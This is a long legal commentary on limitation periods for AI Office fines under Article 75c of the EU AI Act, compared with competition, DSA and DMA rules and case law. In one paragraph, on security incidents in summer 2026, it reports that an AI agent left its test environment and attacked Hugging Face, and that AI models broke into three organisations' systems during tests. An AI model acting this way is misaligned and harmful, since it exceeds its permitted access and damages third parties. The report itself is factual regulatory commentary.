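The period begins on the day the company commits the infringement, even if the AI Office doesn't know about it. Some other legal systems start the period when the authority discovers the breach. If an app used a banned manipulation technique for one week in March 2027 and a former employee reported it in the summer of 2032, the report would come too late for a fine. Early complaints and whistleblower tips therefore matter a great deal.

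The five-year limit applies to every fine under Article 75c, whether for a banned practice or a misleading answer. Each breach has its own period. If a company gave a false answer in 2030 about a chatbot it withdrew in 2027, the AI Office could fine it for the answer until 2035, even if it was too late to fine the company for the chatbot itself.

It is often harder to tell whether a breach is a single event or a lasting one. Several of the bans prohibit placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as making it available in the EU for the first time. On a strict reading, a provider would break such a ban only on launch day. By 2033, the provider of a harmful chatbot launched in March 2027 could then no longer be fined for the launch, even if the chatbot was still online.

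The AI Office would almost certainly reject that reading, and for the newest bans it has good arguments. The law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that the safeguards required of general image tools must also "correct observed or reported misuse". A company can correct reported misuse only after launch, so its duty must continue while it offers the tool. Recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, on EUR-Lex, also suggests that providers who run a system through a website could track how people misuse it.

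The older bans have no such wording on safeguards. But they also cover the "use" of a system, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers arguably uses it every day. The transparency duties are easier to apply, because a company whose chatbot does not make clear that it is a machine is in breach until it fixes the problem.

### The six steps

Rijo says "six investigative steps" would restart the time limit, but the Act does not name any. The AI Office's powers under the Act suggest that these could include requests for information, inspections, orders to keep data or give access to a system, the decision to open an investigation, and preliminary findings. The draft's list may differ. Preliminary findings are the least certain, because they come at the end of an investigation and accuse the company rather than gather evidence.

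Knowing that there are six steps also does not show whether the list is closed. EU laws can set a general rule that any action to investigate a breach restarts the period, and then give examples. Under such a rule, an email asking the company to clarify an earlier answer might be enough. Under a closed list, only the named steps would count, and a company could tell from the letters it had received whether the period had restarted. A closed list would also give the AI Office a reason to choose a formal step when time was short, even if an informal question would get the same information.

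Requests for information are probably the most important case because they take little effort and the AI Office can send them before it opens an investigation. If simple requests restart the time limit, the AI Office could gain years by sending a letter that the company has no duty to answer and probably could not challenge in court. If only requests made by binding decision restart it, the company could ask the Court of Justice to review that decision.

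A successful challenge could also undo the restart, because EU law treats a decision annulled by the Court as if it had never existed. Suppose the period was due to expire in March 2032, the AI Office restarted it with a request in 2031, and the Court annulled that request in 2033. The period would then have expired in March 2032, unless another valid step had restarted it before that date. The AI Office would therefore have a reason to take more than one step that restarts the period.

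The date of a step matters if the deadline is close. If the period expires on 1 March 2032, a request that the AI Office signs on 27 February and the company receives on 2 March would be in time only if the date of signature counts. EU competition law uses the date on which the authority notifies the company, and the same rule would make sense here. It would also prevent an undercover test by officials from restarting the period without the company's knowledge.

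A step against one company may or may not restart the time limit for others involved in the same breach. For example, one subsidiary might build a chatbot while another runs it, and the AI Office might send a request for information only to the first. If a restart applies to the breach as a whole, the second subsidiary's period also begins again, perhaps before it has heard of the case. If a restart applies only to the company that receives the request, the AI Office has to write to both to restart both periods. The risk that a company doesn't know about the request is smaller within a corporate group, where the parent will usually know, than between a platform and an unrelated supplier.

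The Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's rules on limitation periods and considers them good for enforcement and legal certainty. It also asks for equal procedural treatment on time limits.

### Working out the last day for a fine

Without any pauses, the last day is the earlier of two dates:

- five years after the latest restart, or after the start if there has been no restart;
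- ten years after the start.

The table follows a one-day breach on 1 March 2027. It assumes that the six steps include a request for information and the opening of an investigation.

| Event | Five years from this event | Ten years from the start | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach on 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2032 |
| Request on 1 February 2031 | 1 February 2036 | 1 March 2037 | 1 February 2036 |
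| Investigation opened on 1 June 2035 | 1 June 2040 | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2037 |

The request gives the AI Office another three years and 11 months, the time that had passed since the breach. The later a step comes within the period, the more time it adds. Opening the investigation adds only 13 months because of the ten-year cap, and any further steps would add nothing.

A single step could also extend the period to the cap if the AI Office took it on 1 March 2032, the last possible day. A first step after that date would have no effect, because only a period that is still running can restart, and the AI Office could no longer fine the company for the breach.

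The AI Office must adopt the fine by the last day, but it does not have to collect the money or win in court by then. In a large case, it could take many months to get from the preliminary findings to the company's response, all before a fine is adopted. An investigation opened in June 2035 with a final deadline in March 2037 would therefore have to move fairly quickly.

The cap in this example falls on a Sunday. Under the EU's general rules on counting time, a period that ends on a weekend or public holiday runs until the end of the next working day, so the AI Office could probably still adopt its decision on Monday, 2 March 2037.

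### Pauses for court cases

Other EU laws usually suspend the limitation period for a fine while the company's challenge to the decision is before the Court of Justice. Article 75c(8) mentions interruption but not suspension. However, it requires the Commission to specify the limitation periods, "including" the events that interrupt them, and the Commission could argue that this wording leaves room for a rule on suspension.

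A suspension matters if the Court annuls a fine and the AI Office wants to correct the mistake and impose the fine again. In the example above, suppose the AI Office fines the company in October 2036 and the company goes to court on 1 December, three months before the cap. The Court annuls the fine for a procedural error on 1 April 2039. If the period was suspended throughout the court case, the cap moves back by 28 months, from 1 March 2037 to 1 July 2039, and the AI Office has three months left to impose a new fine. Without a suspension, the cap passed during the court case and the AI Office cannot impose a new fine.

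The effect of a pause on the calculation depends on when it happens. Every pause extends the ten-year cap, but only a pause after the latest restart extends the five-year period, because a restart replaces whatever time was left. With pauses, the last day is therefore the earlier of these two dates:

- five years after the latest restart, plus any pauses since then;
- ten years after the start, plus all pauses.

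It also matters which court cases suspend the five-year period. A company might challenge a request for information in 2031, long before any fine. If that challenge suspended the period, the company could be fined for longer because it went to court. If it did not, the company could use up part of the period by contesting every request, although the AI Office could normally continue its investigation in the meantime, because a challenge before the Court does not automatically suspend the decision at issue.

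### Breaches that continue through updates

Companies often update chatbots and may replace the underlying model several times a year. Suppose a company launches a companion app in March 2027 with a feature that breaches one of the Act's bans by exploiting children's loneliness to keep them paying. In June 2028, the company moves the app to a new model but keeps the feature. It removes the feature on 1 February 2030.

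If this is one continuing breach, the AI Office has until 1 February 2035 to fine the company for all of it. If each version is a separate breach, the time limit for the first version expires in June 2033, and a fine in 2034 could cover only the second. That fine would probably be lower, because the AI Office must consider how long a breach lasted.

The first view is more convincing. The ban concerns what the app does to children, and that did not change with the model. An update should end a breach only if it removes the prohibited behaviour. Otherwise a company could start a new limitation period every few weeks by releasing software on its normal schedule.

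The start date is harder to determine when an infringement stops and later resumes. Suppose the feature returns through a faulty update on 1 August 2031 and the company removes it again two months later. If the two episodes are a "repeated" infringement, the period for both begins on 1 October 2031, and the AI Office has until October 2036. If they are separate, the period for the first still expires in February 2035. The Act does not define "repeated". An accidental return after 18 months looks like a new breach, but a company that deliberately brings the feature back under another name would find it much harder to argue that the first episode had ended.

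The ten-year cap also runs only from the end of a continuing breach, so a fine could cover conduct more than ten years old. If a company broke the rules from a product's launch in March 2027 until March 2035, restarts could keep the case open until March 2045, 18 years after the launch. By then, the company might struggle to find anyone who remembered why it had designed the product as it did. The company could have started the period earlier by ending the breach sooner.

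Steps that the AI Office takes during a continuing breach do not restart the five-year period, because it starts only when the breach ends. If the AI Office sent a request in 2030 and the breach ended in 2035, the five years would run from 2035. The request would still be useful for gathering evidence, but the AI Office would have to take another step after the breach ended to gain more time.

The parties may also disagree about when a breach ended. As the accuser, the AI Office would normally have to prove how long the breach lasted, but the company has the release logs. A fix may reach users over several weeks, and some people may keep an old version of an app for years. A company that expects a dispute would do well to record when it changed the system for the last group of users, since the breach may have continued after its engineers finished the fix.

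The problem is most extreme for systems that people download and run themselves, because the provider cannot change their copies. According to recital 12, whether a corrective measure is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. This suggests that a breach of the newest bans ends once the provider has stopped offering the faulty version and done what it reasonably can about existing copies. If the breach lasted until the last copy disappeared, the limitation period might never begin.

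### Cases that the AI Office closes and reopens

The time limit for fining a breach can still run out after a settlement. Suppose a company under investigation ends its breach by changing its chatbot on 1 June 2029, and the AI Office accepts binding commitments and closes the case the same day. Because the breach has ended, the five-year period starts that day. It expires on 1 June 2034 unless a later step restarts it or the final rules suspend it.

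In September 2034, the AI Office learns that the company gave it misleading information during the settlement. It may reopen the case on that ground, but it can no longer fine the company for the original breach. If the misleading information concerned the fix, the AI Office might show that the breach had never stopped. Otherwise it would have to look for a newer breach.

A broken commitment is one such breach, with its own five-year period. If the company broke its commitment in 2033, the AI Office could fine it until at least 2038, but the maximum fine would be lower than for a banned practice. Suspending the period while commitments were in force would close the gap, but would also leave companies open to fines for longer after they had settled.

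### Steps under other laws

A step under the Digital Services Act (DSA) would probably not restart the period under the AI Act. Suppose a platform removes an AI feature on 1 March 2027, Commission officials ask about it in a DSA case in 2029, and the AI Office takes its first step under the AI Act in May 2032. If the DSA request did not restart the period, the AI Office is two months late.

The platform could point out that the October draft, according to its title, covers proceedings under Articles 75c and 75d of the AI Act. The DSA request would also have stated a different legal basis and purpose, so the platform would not have learned from it that a fine under the AI Act was possible. The Commission could reply that both requests came from the same institution and concerned the same feature, but this argument is weak because the time limit applies to a particular breach and the two laws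 impose different duties. The AI Office can avoid the problem by sending its own request before the time limit expires.

The same reasoning applies to cases about general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, some of the AI Office's August 2026 requests concerned model security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The answers might reveal a defect in a chatbot built on one of those models, but the requests concerned the duties of model providers, so they would not restart the time limit for a breach involving the chatbot.

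A national authority's formal request for the AI Office to investigate a chatbot is unlikely to restart the period, because it doesn't come from the AI Office or go to the company. If the authority sends it late in the period, the time limit could expire during the four months the AI Office has to respond. An inspection that a national authority carries out on the AI Office's behalf is more likely to restart the period, since the AI Office ordered it.

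### Conduct before 27 July 2026

Article 75c took effect on 27 July 2026, but some of the duties it enforces are older. Before that date, the AI Office could not use Article 75c to fine a company over an AI system.

The time limit is fairly easy to apply to a breach that began before 27 July 2026 and continued afterwards. If a company used a banned technique from June 2025 until September 2026, the five years run from September 2026. The company could still argue about how much of the earlier period should count towards the fine, particularly the weeks before the Act's penalty rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

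A breach that ended before the AI Office could impose fines is a harder case. Suppose a company used a banned technique only on 1 October 2025. Article 75c(8) sets no special starting date for older conduct, so the five years would end on 1 October 2030. The company would object that the AI Office had no power to fine it at the time of the breach. The AI Office would answer that the ban and the 7% ceiling on fines were already in the Act, and that the amendment only changed which authority could impose the fine.

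EU courts generally apply new procedural rules immediately but apply new substantive rules only to later conduct. A change of authority looks procedural, which helps the AI Office. The company's best reply is that the Act originally required member states to adopt the rules on penalties. If the country concerned had not yet adopted them in October 2025, the company could argue that it faced no enforceable fine when it acted.

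The AI Office has a weaker case for duties that came under the 3% ceiling only through the amendment, such as support for AI literacy. Applying that ceiling to conduct that ended before 27 July 2026 would come close to creating a retroactive penalty.

The restart rules could extend periods that began before the Commission adopted them. This is probably acceptable, because in *Coëme and Others v. Belgium* (2000) the European Court of Human Rights allowed a new law to extend a limitation period that had not yet expired. The restart rules should also be in force long before February 2030, so they would not revive an expired case about the bans.

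A step that the AI Office takes before the restart rules are in force may not restart the time limit. That would rarely matter, because the AI Office could take another step once they are in force. It would have even more time under the newest bans, because a breach that ended on the first day of those bans could lead to a fine until December 2031 without any restart.

### Findings of a breach without a fine

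Read literally, the time limit in Article 75c(8) applies to more than fines. It covers "the powers conferred on the AI Office by this Article", and the first of those powers is to adopt a decision that a company has broken the rules. On that reading, once the time limit expired, the AI Office could not formally establish a breach even if it did not seek a fine. Such a decision can help, for example, people who want to sue the company for compensation.

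The broad wording may be an accident of drafting. A similar sentence in the DSA refers only to the articles on fines and periodic penalty payments, because the power to find a breach is in a separate article. In the AI Act, lawmakers put all three powers in Article 75c, so the phrase "this Article" also covers the finding. Nothing in the wording of paragraph 8 suggests that they meant to protect companies from late findings.

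The Commission also seems to have mainly penalties in mind. Its consultation page, which Rijo quotes, describes the draft as covering "limitation periods for penalties". A company would reply that the Act should be applied as written and that the Commission cannot narrow it through an implementing regulation. The outcome is hard to predict, because the Act's wording more clearly supports the company, but the Commission probably has the better account of what lawmakers intended.

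The dispute would matter only for breaches that had ended. If a chatbot still breaks the rules, the limitation period has not begun, and the AI Office can establish the breach and order changes. Paragraph 8 does not limit the AI Office's powers outside Article 75c, such as requesting information or ordering corrective action under the market surveillance rules. A company that ignored a new order would commit a new breach with its own five-year limit.

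Periodic penalty payments are subject to the same time limit, but it will rarely help a company that is still refusing to cooperate. A refusal to answer a binding request is usually a continuing breach, so the five years begin only when the company complies. If a company refused from 1 March until 1 May 2028, the AI Office would have until 1 May 2033 to fine it for the refusal. The Office could hardly start daily payments after the refusal ended, because the company would already have complied.

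### Collecting the fine

The second five-year period, for collecting a fine, begins when the decision becomes final, meaning the company can no longer challenge it. A company has a little over two months to go to court. The decision becomes final when that time runs out or, if the company goes to court, when the case and any appeal are over.

If the AI Office fines a company in January 2033 and the company loses its last appeal on 18 June 2037, the AI Office has until 18 June 2042 to collect the money. The ten-year cap on imposing the fine no longer matters, because the AI Office met it in 2033. If a company committed a one-day breach in March 2027, was fined in early 2037 and then spent four years in court, the AI Office could still collect the fine in 2046.

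The Commission can ask for payment before the decision is final, because going to court does not by itself postpone a fine. Companies that challenge EU fines usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If a company does neither, the Commission can enforce its decision through the national courts, under the national rules that apply to other debts. The second period therefore matters most when a company has few assets in the EU or is close to insolvency.

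Article 75c(8) also requires the Commission to specify which events interrupt this second period. The six investigative steps would make little sense here because the investigation is over. Under other EU laws, an attempt to enforce payment usually interrupts the period, and the period is suspended while the company has been given extra time to pay. If the final regulation follows that model, a company could not escape a fine by asking to pay in instalments and waiting five years.

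The second period also applies to the power to "enforce decisions" under Article 75c, so it covers orders to change an AI system as well as payments. Suppose an order to remove a feature becomes final in 2030, and the company obeys but brings the feature back in 2036. The AI Office may no longer be able to enforce the old order with daily payments. It could still open a new case about the feature, with a new five-year period, but it would have to prove the breach again.

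## How do other EU time limits for fines work, and have they decided cases?

The October draft follows a pattern that EU competition law has used for more than fifty years. In *ACF Chemiefarma* (1970), a case about a quinine cartel, the Court of Justice rejected a company's argument that the Commission had acted too late. The Court reasoned that no EU law set a time limit for fines, and that the legislature must set such a limit in advance for it to give legal certainty. The Council did so in 1974 with Regulation 2988/74, which gave the Commission five years to fine a cartel, let investigative steps restart the period and capped the total at ten years. Later laws repeat these rules, often word for word.

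### The same formula in five laws

The table compares the October draft with four sets of rules already in force. They cover general-purpose AI models, competition, the largest online services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the market power of the biggest digital companies.

| Law | Length | Start | Steps that interrupt | Cap | Suspension |
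|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October draft, with Article 75c(8) of the AI Act | 5 years | Day of the breach, or its end if it continues or recurs | Six investigative steps | 10 years | Not mentioned in Article 75c(8) |
| Model proceedings regulation, Article 10 | 5 years | Same | Any investigative action by the Commission, including requests for information, requests for access to evaluate a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings | 10 years, plus suspensions | While the Commission's decision is before the EU courts |
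| Competition: Regulation 1/2003, Article 25 | 5 years, or 3 for breaches of the rules on information requests and inspections | Same | Any investigative action by the Commission or a national competition authority, including written requests for information, written inspection orders, the opening of proceedings and the statement of objections | 10 or 6 years, plus suspensions | Same |
| DSA, Article 77 | 5 years | Same | Any investigative action by the Commission or a national Digital Services Coordinator, including requests for information, inspections and the opening of proceedings | 10 years, plus suspensions | Same |
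| DMA, Article 32 | 5 years | Same | Any investigative action by the Commission, including requests for information, written inspection orders and the opening of proceedings | 10 years, plus suspensions | Same |

The length, start and cap in the October draft are therefore standard. The restarts, which Rijo puts in his headline, will be familiar to any company that has been through a competition case.

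The draft lists six steps that restart the period, compared with four in the model proceedings regulation and in competition law, and three in the DSA and the DMA. The longer list does not necessarily make the draft stricter, because the other lists only give examples, and under those laws any investigative action restarts the period. If the draft's six steps are the only ones that count, it would be the most favourable to companies of the five sets of rules.

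Competition law is the only one of the four existing regimes to name the statement of objections, its equivalent of preliminary findings. Its omission from the others makes little difference, since sending a company formal accusations is plainly an action taken for the purpose of proceedings. Article 5 of the model proceedings regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures against a model before it opens a case. Article 10 does not name such an order, but its general wording would cover it for the same reason.

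The laws differ more on whose steps can restart the period and who is affected by them. A letter from a national competition authority, or from a national Digital Services Coordinator under the DSA, can restart the period for a Commission fine. Under the model proceedings regulation, only the Commission's steps can do so. Under competition law and the DMA, the period restarts on the day at least one company involved receives notice of the step. The model proceedings regulation has no such rule, so in theory the Commission could argue that an internal step, such as asking an expert to study a model, restarted the period without the provider's knowledge.

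In competition law, a step against one member of a cartel restarts the time limit for every member. This makes sense for cartels because their members break the law together. Article 10 of the model proceedings regulation refers to "a specific provider" and the conduct of "that provider", which suggests that each provider has its own time limit.

Competition law also sets a shorter time limit for fining companies that obstruct an investigation. The Commission has three years to fine a company for a misleading answer to a request for information, with a cap of six years. Article 75c(8) of the AI Act has no shorter period for such breaches.

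### Where the rules are written

In competition law, the DSA and the DMA, the main law lists the steps that restart the time limit. The Commission cannot add a step by itself. The Council would have to amend the competition rules, and the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the DSA or the DMA.

For AI systems, the lawmakers who wrote the AI Act set the length and start of the limitation period and left the rules on restarting it to the Commission, as euaiact.com's *Article 75c* shows. For models, they set no limitation period. Article 101 of the Act provides for the Commission to set detailed procedural arrangements but does not mention time limits, and in recital 5 of the model proceedings regulation, the Commission says only that it is "appropriate to introduce limitation periods". The Commission therefore chose the five-year period for models itself. It could change that period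 to four or seven years through another implementing regulation, but it could not do the same for systems.

The Commission evidently based Article 10 on the older laws. The article deals with the time limit for "fines or periodic penalty payments", although Article 101 of the AI Act allows only fines against model providers. The phrase makes sense in competition law, where the Commission can impose both.

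The same regulation shows how the Commission might fill the gap that Article 75c(8) leaves on collecting fines. Under Article 11, the five-year period for collecting a fine restarts when the Commission changes the amount, refuses a request to change it, or takes any action to enforce payment, or when a member state takes such action at the Commission's request. The period pauses while the company has extra time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement. There is no cap, so if the Commission tries to collect an unpaid fine every four years, its right to the money never expires. Competition law works the same way.

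### The first requests to model providers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, almost certainly on 24 August, although Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. These requests are the first real test of Article 10.

The best evidence against the later date is Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, says the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. The article describes both sets of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright, so the Commission must have sent both before 29 August.

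Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the exact date, Monday 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he is likely to have seen the letters. Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) gives the same date. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

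The model proceedings regulation was already in force when the AI Office sent the requests, so they could restart the time limit. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but their form does not seem to matter, because Article 10 covers all "requests for documentation or other information", whether or not the Commission makes them by binding decision. The October draft may well treat requests about AI systems the same way, although the Act separates simple requests from binding ones more sharply for those systems.

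The August requests can have had very little effect on the time limit. If one of the companies questioned about copyright had still not published a required summary of its training data, its breach was continuing. The five-year period had therefore not begun and could not be restarted.

A request could make a difference only to a breach that had already ended. Suppose a provider of one of the most advanced models closed a security gap on 10 August 2026. Without the request, the Commission could fine it until about 10 August 2031. A request about security on 24 August extended that deadline by two weeks. The same request in the summer of 2030 would have added almost four years. The dispute over 24 or 29 August therefore changes the deadline for such a breach by five days at most.

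Some recipients may not have committed a breach. The duties for models began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the duties depend on the model's date, type and maker, and that a request does not establish an infringement. In October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some from Chinese companies.

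The open wording of Article 10 also matters for providers that did not receive a request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some had not received one because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Informal talks are not on the list of steps that restart the time limit. A provider could argue that the talks were ordinary supervision and did not restart it, while the Commission could describe them as action for the purpose of an investigation.

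That argument could arise over two security incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 1 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission was "in close contact" with both companies, according to Boursorama. In November, Uuk wrote that the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents. If either incident involved a breach that has ended, a formal request would settle when the five years restarted, while phone calls alone would leave both sides arguing about the date in 2031.

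### Fines that came too late

Limitation periods rarely decide cases against the Commission, but the EU courts have annulled some fines because of them. In *CMA CGM and Others* (T-213/00), in 2003, the General Court annulled fines of almost €7 million on a group of shipping lines because the Commission had imposed them too late, but upheld the finding that the companies had broken competition law. (The General Court, called the Court of First Instance at the time, is the lower of the two EU courts that hear these cases.)

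Under the same judgment, a request for information restarts the period only if the investigation needs it, so a request sent solely to prolong the period does not restart it. The same principle would probably apply to the AI Office. A company would find it hard to prove that a request was sent only to gain time, though, because there is nearly always more information the AI Office could seek about a chatbot.

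*Sumitomo Chemical* (T-22/02 and T-23/02), decided in 2005, concerned what the Commission can do once it is too late to impose a fine. Two Japanese companies had taken part in cartels for vitamin H and folic acid that ended in 1994. The Commission accepted that it could no longer fine them, but in 2001 it still issued a decision finding that they had broken the law. The companies argued in court that the time limit covered this finding too.

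The General Court disagreed about the time limit, ruling that it applied only to penalties. But it still annulled the decision against the two companies, because the Commission had not shown a legitimate interest in establishing an old infringement. The Commission had argued that the finding could deter repeat offences and help victims claim compensation, but the judges wanted it to explain why these reasons applied to these particular companies.

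The Commission did better in a case about a cartel of traders in European government bonds. In May 2021, it fined three banks a total of €371 million. It did not fine Bank of America and Natixis, which had left the cartel in 2008 and 2009, because their limitation periods had expired before the investigation began in 2015. It still named them as participants, and this time it explained its interest in doing so. The General Court largely upheld the decision in 2025.

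These cases matter for how Article 75c(8) is read, because read literally it sets a deadline for findings as well as fines. In competition law, Article 25 refers only to the articles on fines and periodic penalty payments, so the Commission can still establish an old infringement if it gives good reasons. If the Court of Justice read the AI Act literally, the AI Office could not establish an old infringement even with good reasons.

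### When a breach ends

The date on which a time limit starts can also decide a case. In *Eltel* (C-450/19), decided in 2021, the Finnish competition authority had sought a fine of €35 million for bid rigging over the construction of a power line. Finnish law gave it five years from the end of the infringement to bring a case. Eltel signed the contract in June 2007 and finished the work in November 2009, and the authority brought its case in October 2014. The case was in time only if the infringement had lasted until the work was finished.

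The Court of Justice held that the infringement ended when the contract fixed the price, normally on the day of signature. After that, the customer could no longer get a better offer from a competitor, and the damage was complete. The customer's continued payments at the inflated price did not prolong the infringement.

For AI systems, *Eltel* suggests that the time limit would run from the end of the breach, even if its effects continued. Suppose that in March 2030 a company withdraws a hiring tool that broke the rules for high-risk systems. Some of the applicants it wrongly rejected may be worse off for years, but the five years would still run from March 2030. *Eltel* helps companies less when a chatbot with a prohibited feature stays online, because new people encounter the feature every day.

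### One company's lawsuit and another company's deadline

Restarting a time limit and suspending it can affect different companies. *ArcelorMittal Luxembourg* (C-201/09 P, decided in 2011) arose from a steel beam cartel that ended in January 1991. The Commission sent its formal accusations to a subsidiary, TradeARBED, but in 1994 it fined the parent company, ARBED. ARBED challenged the fine, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 2003 because ARBED itself had never received the accusations.

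The Commission tried again in November 2006, fining the parent and two subsidiaries €10 million and making each liable for the whole amount. By then almost 16 years had passed since the cartel ended, so the fine depended on the suspension of the time limit during ARBED's lawsuit, which had lasted more than nine years.

The Court held that the suspension applied only to ARBED, the company that had gone to court. ARBED's new fine was in time, but the two subsidiaries' fines came years too late. The Court contrasted this with restarts, which under the rules on steel cartels affected every company that took part. The suspension rule did not mention other companies, and one company's lawsuit normally has no effect on others.

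The AI Office could face the same problem with a chatbot that one subsidiary developed and another ran. If it fined only the developer, lost in court after eight years and then decided that the operator was responsible, it would probably be too late to fine the operator. The Commission could avoid this by addressing its first decision to every company in the group that it might want to fine. It could also write a wider rule on suspending the time limit, but that would expose a company to a late fine because of a lawsuit it had no say in.

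### Restart rules that are too narrow

National time limits must also let authorities enforce EU law effectively. *Whiteland* (C-308/19), decided in 2021, concerned Romania's five-year limitation period. The Romanian competition authority opened an investigation into food retailers in September 2009 and fined Whiteland, a supplier, in April 2015. A court in Bucharest annulled the fine because it read the national law to mean that opening the investigation was the last step that could restart the period. On that reading, the authority's later steps did not count, and its time had run out in September 2014.

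The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow a rule that gives an authority exactly five years from the day it opens a case if the rule creates a "systemic risk" that infringements will go unpunished. Competition cases need complicated factual and economic analysis, so an authority might not finish in that time. The Court left the Romanian judges to decide whether that risk existed.

The October draft is not too narrow in this sense, because it lists six steps that would restart the time limit and would allow up to ten years. *Whiteland* matters more for the national authorities that supervise most AI systems. Article 99 of the AI Act, on national penalties, sets no limitation period, so each country applies its own. If a country's law allowed only one restart, at the opening of a case, its authority could use *Whiteland* to argue that later steps should also restart the period. The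 judgment concerned competition law, but the Court based it partly on member states' general duty to enforce EU law effectively.

### Fining Intel twice

A suspension can extend the period by years, as in the case of the chip maker Intel. In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position through rebates and through payments to computer makers to delay or limit products with a rival's chips. Intel challenged the decision in court in July 2009. The case went to the Court of Justice and then back to the General Court, which annulled the whole fine in January 2022. The General Court rejected the Commission's analysis of the rebates but upheld the finding on the payments.

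On 22 September 2023, the Commission fined Intel again, this time €376 million for the payments alone. In December 2025, the General Court reduced the fine to about €237 million.

The payments had ended in December 2006, so the second fine came almost 17 years later. It was nevertheless well within the ten-year cap. Only two stretches of time counted:

- from December 2006 until Intel went to court in July 2009, about two years and seven months;
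- from the annulment in January 2022 until the new fine in September 2023, about one year and eight months.

Together they make about four years and three months. The real total is smaller because the Commission's 2022 appeal against the annulment suspended the period again. The 12 and a half years of Intel's own lawsuit did not count.

Without the suspension, the cap would have expired in December 2016, while the first fine was still in court. Intel could then have escaped any fine for conduct that the judges agreed was illegal. This is the strongest practical argument for a suspension in the rules for AI systems, because large companies nearly always challenge large fines.

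### How long investigations take

Whether five or ten years is enough depends on how fast the Commission works. The table shows how long some of its best-known cases against digital companies took, from formal opening to decision. The two DSA cases without a fine ended in binding commitments.

| Case | Law | Opened | Decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Competition | November 2010 | June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
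| Google Android | Competition | April 2015 | July 2018 | 3 years 3 months |
| Apple, music streaming | Competition | June 2020 | March 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| Meta, Facebook Marketplace | Competition | June 2021 | November 2024 | 3 years 5 months |
| Google, advertising technology | Competition | June 2021 | September 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| X, including its blue checkmarks | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years |
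| TikTok, advertising archive (commitments) | DSA | February 2024 | December 2025 | 1 year 10 months |
| AliExpress (commitments) | DSA | March 2024 | June 2025 | 1 year 3 months |
| Apple and Meta, one case each | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 1 year 1 month |

The newer laws have been much faster so far. Under the DMA, the Commission should try to finish such cases within 12 months, and it missed that target by only a month for Apple and Meta. The Google cases took longer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had announced a DMA fine of €890 million by the end of July 2026. If that fine comes from the cases the Commission opened against Google in March 2024, those cases took about two years and four months.

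These figures make the DSA and the DMA look somewhat faster than they are. Both laws are young, so a case that takes six years cannot appear in the table yet. For instance, the DSA investigation of Grok will be counted only when it ends. The competition cases in the table are also among the largest, and smaller ones may be quicker.

Most of these cases would have met a five-year limit even if the breach had ended on the day the investigation opened. Google Shopping is the exception, but the limit had not begun to run there because Google was still favouring its own shopping service when the Commission fined it. In cases about digital products, the company is usually defending a feature it still offers, so the limitation period does not affect the case.

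Cartels are different because they are secret and have often ended by the time the Commission hears of them. A cartel of truck makers ended in January 2011, when inspectors arrived. The Commission fined most of its members in July 2016, five and a half years later. It fined Scania, which refused to settle, in September 2017, six years and eight months after the cartel ended. Without restarts of the time limit, all of these fines would have been too late.

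The bond traders' cartel case came much closer to the ten-year cap. The cartel ended in November 2011, the investigation began in 2015, and the banks received €371 million in fines in May 2021, about six months before the cap would have barred the fines.

Cases under the AI Act could resemble either type. A chatbot that does not disclose it is a machine is easy to notice, so the AI Office would probably act while the breach continued. But a banned manipulation technique can be hidden in a system's instructions, and a company may remove it after a few months without anyone outside noticing. Suppose a former employee reports it two years later, and the investigation takes 3 years and 9 months, as the typical competition case in the table did. The fine would then come 5 years and 9 months after the breach ended, and the AI Office would need to restart the time limit once to impose it.

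If the Commission works at the pace it has set under the DSA and the DMA, it would usually finish AI Act cases without needing to restart the time limit. A two-year investigation leaves up to three of the five years for someone to discover the breach. The restarts should therefore matter in only a minority of cases, mostly those about hidden conduct that ended long before anyone discovered it.

The ten-year cap should very rarely prevent a fine. A report would have to arrive almost five years after the breach, and the investigation would then have to last another five. A case is more likely to reach the cap after a fine is annulled, because a second attempt to impose one can come a decade or more after the first. Whether the AI Office could still make that attempt would depend on the suspension.

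An authority may drop a breach, or never investigate it, because the time limit has expired. Decided cases cannot show how often this happens. Bank of America and Natixis appear in a decision only because other banks stayed in the cartel longer. If every bank had left in 2009, there would probably have been no decision.

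## Who could read the evidence in the Commission's file?

In a case about a general-purpose AI model, the accused company gets copies of the evidence cited against it, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named may read the full file. The October draft probably sets up the same two levels of access in cases about AI systems.

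### Why an accused company may see the file

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, gives every person access to "his or her file". EU courts apply this right to companies too. The same sentence of the Charter protects business secrets, so the Commission has to respect both the right of access and the secrecy of business information.

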